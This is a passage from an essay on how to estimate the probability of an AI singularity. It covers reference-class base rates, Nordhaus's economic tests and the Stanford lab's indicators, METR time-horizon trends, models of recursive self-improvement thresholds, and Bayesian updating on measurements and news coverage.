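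The 5% is also only a starting point, because it leaves out all evidence about how close anyone is to AGI. A person who came out of isolation in 2026 and tried a current AI system would have good reason to raise it. The 5% does not cover what happens after AGI either. With the invented figures from the earlier three-step example (a 50% chance of self-acceleration given AGI, and a 30% chance of a singularity given both), a 5% chance of AGI implies a less than 1% chance of a singularity.

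### Which cases count as similar

Sceptics often compare the singularity to religious prophecies of the end of the world, all of which have failed. But a reference class of "failed prophecies" contains only failures by definition, so it can't show how often predictions fail. A fairer class would contain every prediction of radical change, including those that came true, such as the atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's 1914 novel, but nobody has a complete list.

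New technologies are a more natural comparison, but the data Davidson trusted most are about mathematical conjectures. He cites an AI Impacts study that found a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. He thought this was the least informative of his comparisons, because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

Believers tend to prefer a base rate drawn from past accelerations in economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years after the spread of farming and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. A third jump of similar size would make it double within about a month. On this view a singularity would be the next acceleration, but there have been only two, and the probability depends on how one counts the time between them. If every year counts equally, two accelerations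 in roughly 10,000 years give any twenty-year period a 0.4% chance of containing one. Davidson instead assumed that the chance in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. From the same two events he got an upper limit of 1/130 a year, or about 14% over twenty years.

That is a difference of about thirty-five times, and no new fact about AI is involved. I think Davidson's way of counting is more sensible

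, since far more people do research now than in the Bronze Age, but someone raised on stories of accelerating progress might adopt it without looking for a reason.

The choice of reference class determines how much evidence the claim needs. Thorstad gave the singularity a low prior and demanded extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, had already argued that transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it sounds. He mainly meant AI that could automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. He based his argument partly on Davidson's prior and on the point that growth in the last few centuries has already been extraordinary by historical standards.

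To reach 50%, a claim that starts at 5% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 19, and a claim that starts at 0.1% needs 999. A few good measurements could supply a ratio of 19 but probably not 999. Karnofsky's answer works better for the arrival of AI that can automate research than for what happens afterward, because automating research doesn't guarantee that technology will advance ten times faster.

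Raising the first-year chance from 1/1,000 to 1/100 multiplies the odds of AGI within twenty years by 6.3. A published forecast multiplies those odds by at most about 1.17, so a reader would have to mistakenly count a dozen forecasts as independent to shift the odds as much.

### Signs in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for a singularity in American economic statistics. He defined it as growth above 20% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate in a rich country. His definition covers output, not technology, and has no five-year limit.

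Computers can improve enormously without having this effect, because people can't eat software and factories still need workers, energy and materials. Nordhaus thought that the outcome depends on how easily producers can replace those inputs with information technology. In his model:

growth of output = α × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here h is the rate at which information technology improves, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. If producers can easily substitute capital for labour (an "elasticity of substitution" above 1), α rises towards 1 and the first term dominates. Because the economy produces its own capital, faster output growth speeds up capital growth, which speeds up output growth again. If substitution is difficult, α falls towards zero and growth slows to the growth rate of labour. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25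 and technology improving by 10% a year, and growth rose beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years.

He derived six tests from this model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates three of them monthly and has added others:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
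| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Negative | Dropped |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Two measures mild, one strong |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped |

Even the positive results pointed to a distant date. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20% once capital's share of income passed 80%. If that share kept rising at the same rate, it would pass 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years.

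Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rated six of its twelve indicators neutral, four mild and two strong on 1 July 2026, and concluded that there was "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. It dropped two of Nordhaus's tests because nobody produces timely figures for them. It also dropped his test of the capital-output ratio because a singularity could move the ratio either way. Companies might build up capital before automation raises output, which would raise the ratio, but during runaway growth each unit of capital would probably produce ever more, which would lower it. If so, Nordhaus's negative result on that test has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

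A rating of "strong" isn't a likelihood ratio either. The lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level and calls a value mild evidence if it exceeds 80% of simulated outcomes, and strong if it exceeds 95%. About 2.4 of the twelve indicators should therefore rate mild or above by chance alone. Six did, but three of those measure information capital, so they overlap. An old trend can also count as evidence just by continuing after 2010. Capital's share of income was already rising in the 1990s, long before anyone could use a language model for research.

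Stories can influence some of these indicators more than others. Investors who expect an explosion of wealth have less reason to save, so real interest rates should rise when enough of them believe the story, whether or not it is true. The lab changed its rating for interest rates from neutral to mild between its June and July editions. Purchases of computers and software also depend partly on what companies expect. Output and productivity are much harder to raise by belief alone, and the lab rated their growth neutral.

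But people still tell stories about productivity before the figures are settled. In February, Fortune reported an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He called this the start of a "harvest phase" after years of investment in AI, though he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. The Economist put the same year's growth at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average, in an article that The Nightly republished as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compared the recent growth to that of 2009, when employers cut labour faster than output fell, rather than to the computer boom of the 1990s. In July,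 Brynjolfsson's lab found no break from recent levels of labour productivity.

Nordhaus's tests are more useful for identifying an economy that has already been transformed than for predicting an intelligence explosion. His model assumes that technology improves at a constant rate and doesn't include AI that improves AI. The feedback loop Good described could start inside a few laboratories years before it affected national statistics, so flat productivity today is only slightly more likely if no singularity is coming than if one is. Difficult substitution wouldn't rule out a singularity either. In the growth model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data and capital each allow only finite growth alone, but together they produce runaway growth without the easy substitution that Nordhaus required.

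### From a trend to a runaway

The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. It fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is 50%, so h is called the agent's "time horizon". An agent with a two-hour horizon fails half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent itself may take much more or less time.

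METR estimated the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, it could say only "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above that unreliable with its present tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that an agent often fails, and it has too few long tasks of this kind. It therefore can no longer give exact values, just when a feedback loop might begin to affect them.

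Extending the trend requires choosing a doubling time. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes seven doublings. That would take 20 months at METR's rate since 2024 (one doubling every 89 days) and 45 months at its rate since 2019 (one every 196 days). There are respectable arguments for both rates, so a forecaster who finds the singularity story convincing may prefer the recent one, while a forecaster who expects a bubble to burst may prefer the rate since 2019.

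None of these extrapolations leads to a singularity, because steady doubling never turns into runaway growth. A forecaster gets runaway growth only by assuming that the doubling time keeps shrinking, as *AI 2027*'s timeline model did. The doubling time did shrink after 2024, but that single change could be the beginning of a feedback loop, the effect of more spending and new training methods, or the steep middle of an S-curve. The past data are consistent with all three, as they were with both of titotal's curves.

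### Measuring the loop directly

A more direct test is whether AI is speeding up AI research. The most prominent figure comes from Anthropic, which reports that AI leads 26% of its research, based on ratings by the company's own models. That share doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, though. By the arithmetic of Thorstad's bottleneck example, if AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

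Spending is an even less direct measure of speed. An OpenAI chart that Willison described in September shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that a jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Spending on agents rises if they help researchers, but also if researchers merely expect them to help.

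METR tested how much AI agents could speed up a language model's training without much human help. People had already made a small model train 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, with each further 1% taking roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it, and The Decoder reported that they made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot helping to pick apples. Many researchers report that agents get only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements. If so, an early burst of improvements may not last.

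Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Using the λ and β of the earlier growth model, their condition is:

(λ / β) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

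Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. The first factor is r, which Chan and colleagues put between 1.2 and 1.9. If r is 1.5, a runaway requires the other two factors to multiply to more than 0.67. They could easily do so once AI does nearly all the research, but may fall short while people still do most of it. So r can be above 1 today without a runaway.

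However, the two papers are not independent. Chan and colleagues took their estimates from work by Whitfill and Ho, and Whitfill is one of the other paper's nine authors.

Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough calculation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9%, so the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's research results as flat, which is consistent with a loop below the threshold.

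The loop's 9% falls short of the 15% threshold, but that result could easily change. If the return to research were twice as high, the threshold would fall to 7.5% and the loop would pass it. Published estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient range from 3.5 to 10 times a year, nearly a twofold difference on the model's logarithmic scale. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which can be wrong. In METR's earlier trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. A story about accelerating research could lead engineers to report larger gains without making them more productive.

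In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out either a long, rapid acceleration or a short one. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. Even if that process ends up needing no computing power at all, overall efficiency only doubles, and then the acceleration ends. AI might also become excellent at improving algorithms without improving as fast at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and it would leave technology as a whole far short of a tenfold speed-up.

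### One update from a measurement

METR's later finding that AI development at Anthropic had become very roughly twice as fast shows how a measurement can move a forecast. Suppose a reader gives the singularity claim a 10% chance before METR reports. She considers three possible results, with invented probabilities:

| METR finds | If a singularity is coming | If it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Her 10% becomes |
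|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear speed-up | 30% | 70% | 0.43 | 4.5% |
| About twice as fast | 50% | 25% | 2 | 18% |
| Much more than twice as fast | 20% | 5% | 4 | 31% |

The finding of a twofold speed-up doubles her odds because she gave METR only a 25% chance of finding it if no singularity was coming. That probability limits the finding's likelihood ratio to at most 1/0.25 = 4, compared with about 1.17 for a published prediction of human-level AI. A different result could also have lowered her credence by more than half, whereas one more retelling of Good's argument had almost no chance of lowering it.

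A measurement loses much of this advantage if somebody can choose which measurement to publish. A company might have three independent measures of its pace, each with the probabilities in the table, and announce only the best. The chance that at least one shows a twofold speed-up or more is 97% if a singularity is coming (1 − 0.3³) and 66% if it isn't (1 − 0.7³), so the ratio for the announcement is about 1.5. METR's team did its own analysis, which helps, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how much the result depends on the choice of measure.

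Suppose the reader then sees ten newspaper articles about METR's finding. Once METR has published it, journalists are equally likely to write about it whether or not a singularity is coming, so each article has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should stay at 18%. If she doubled the odds for each article, she would reach 99.6%. The same applies to *RSI Is the New AGI*, which retold Anthropic's report that Claude writes 80% of the company's code. A reader who first learns of a measurement from such an article should update on it then, and not again when she reads the original.
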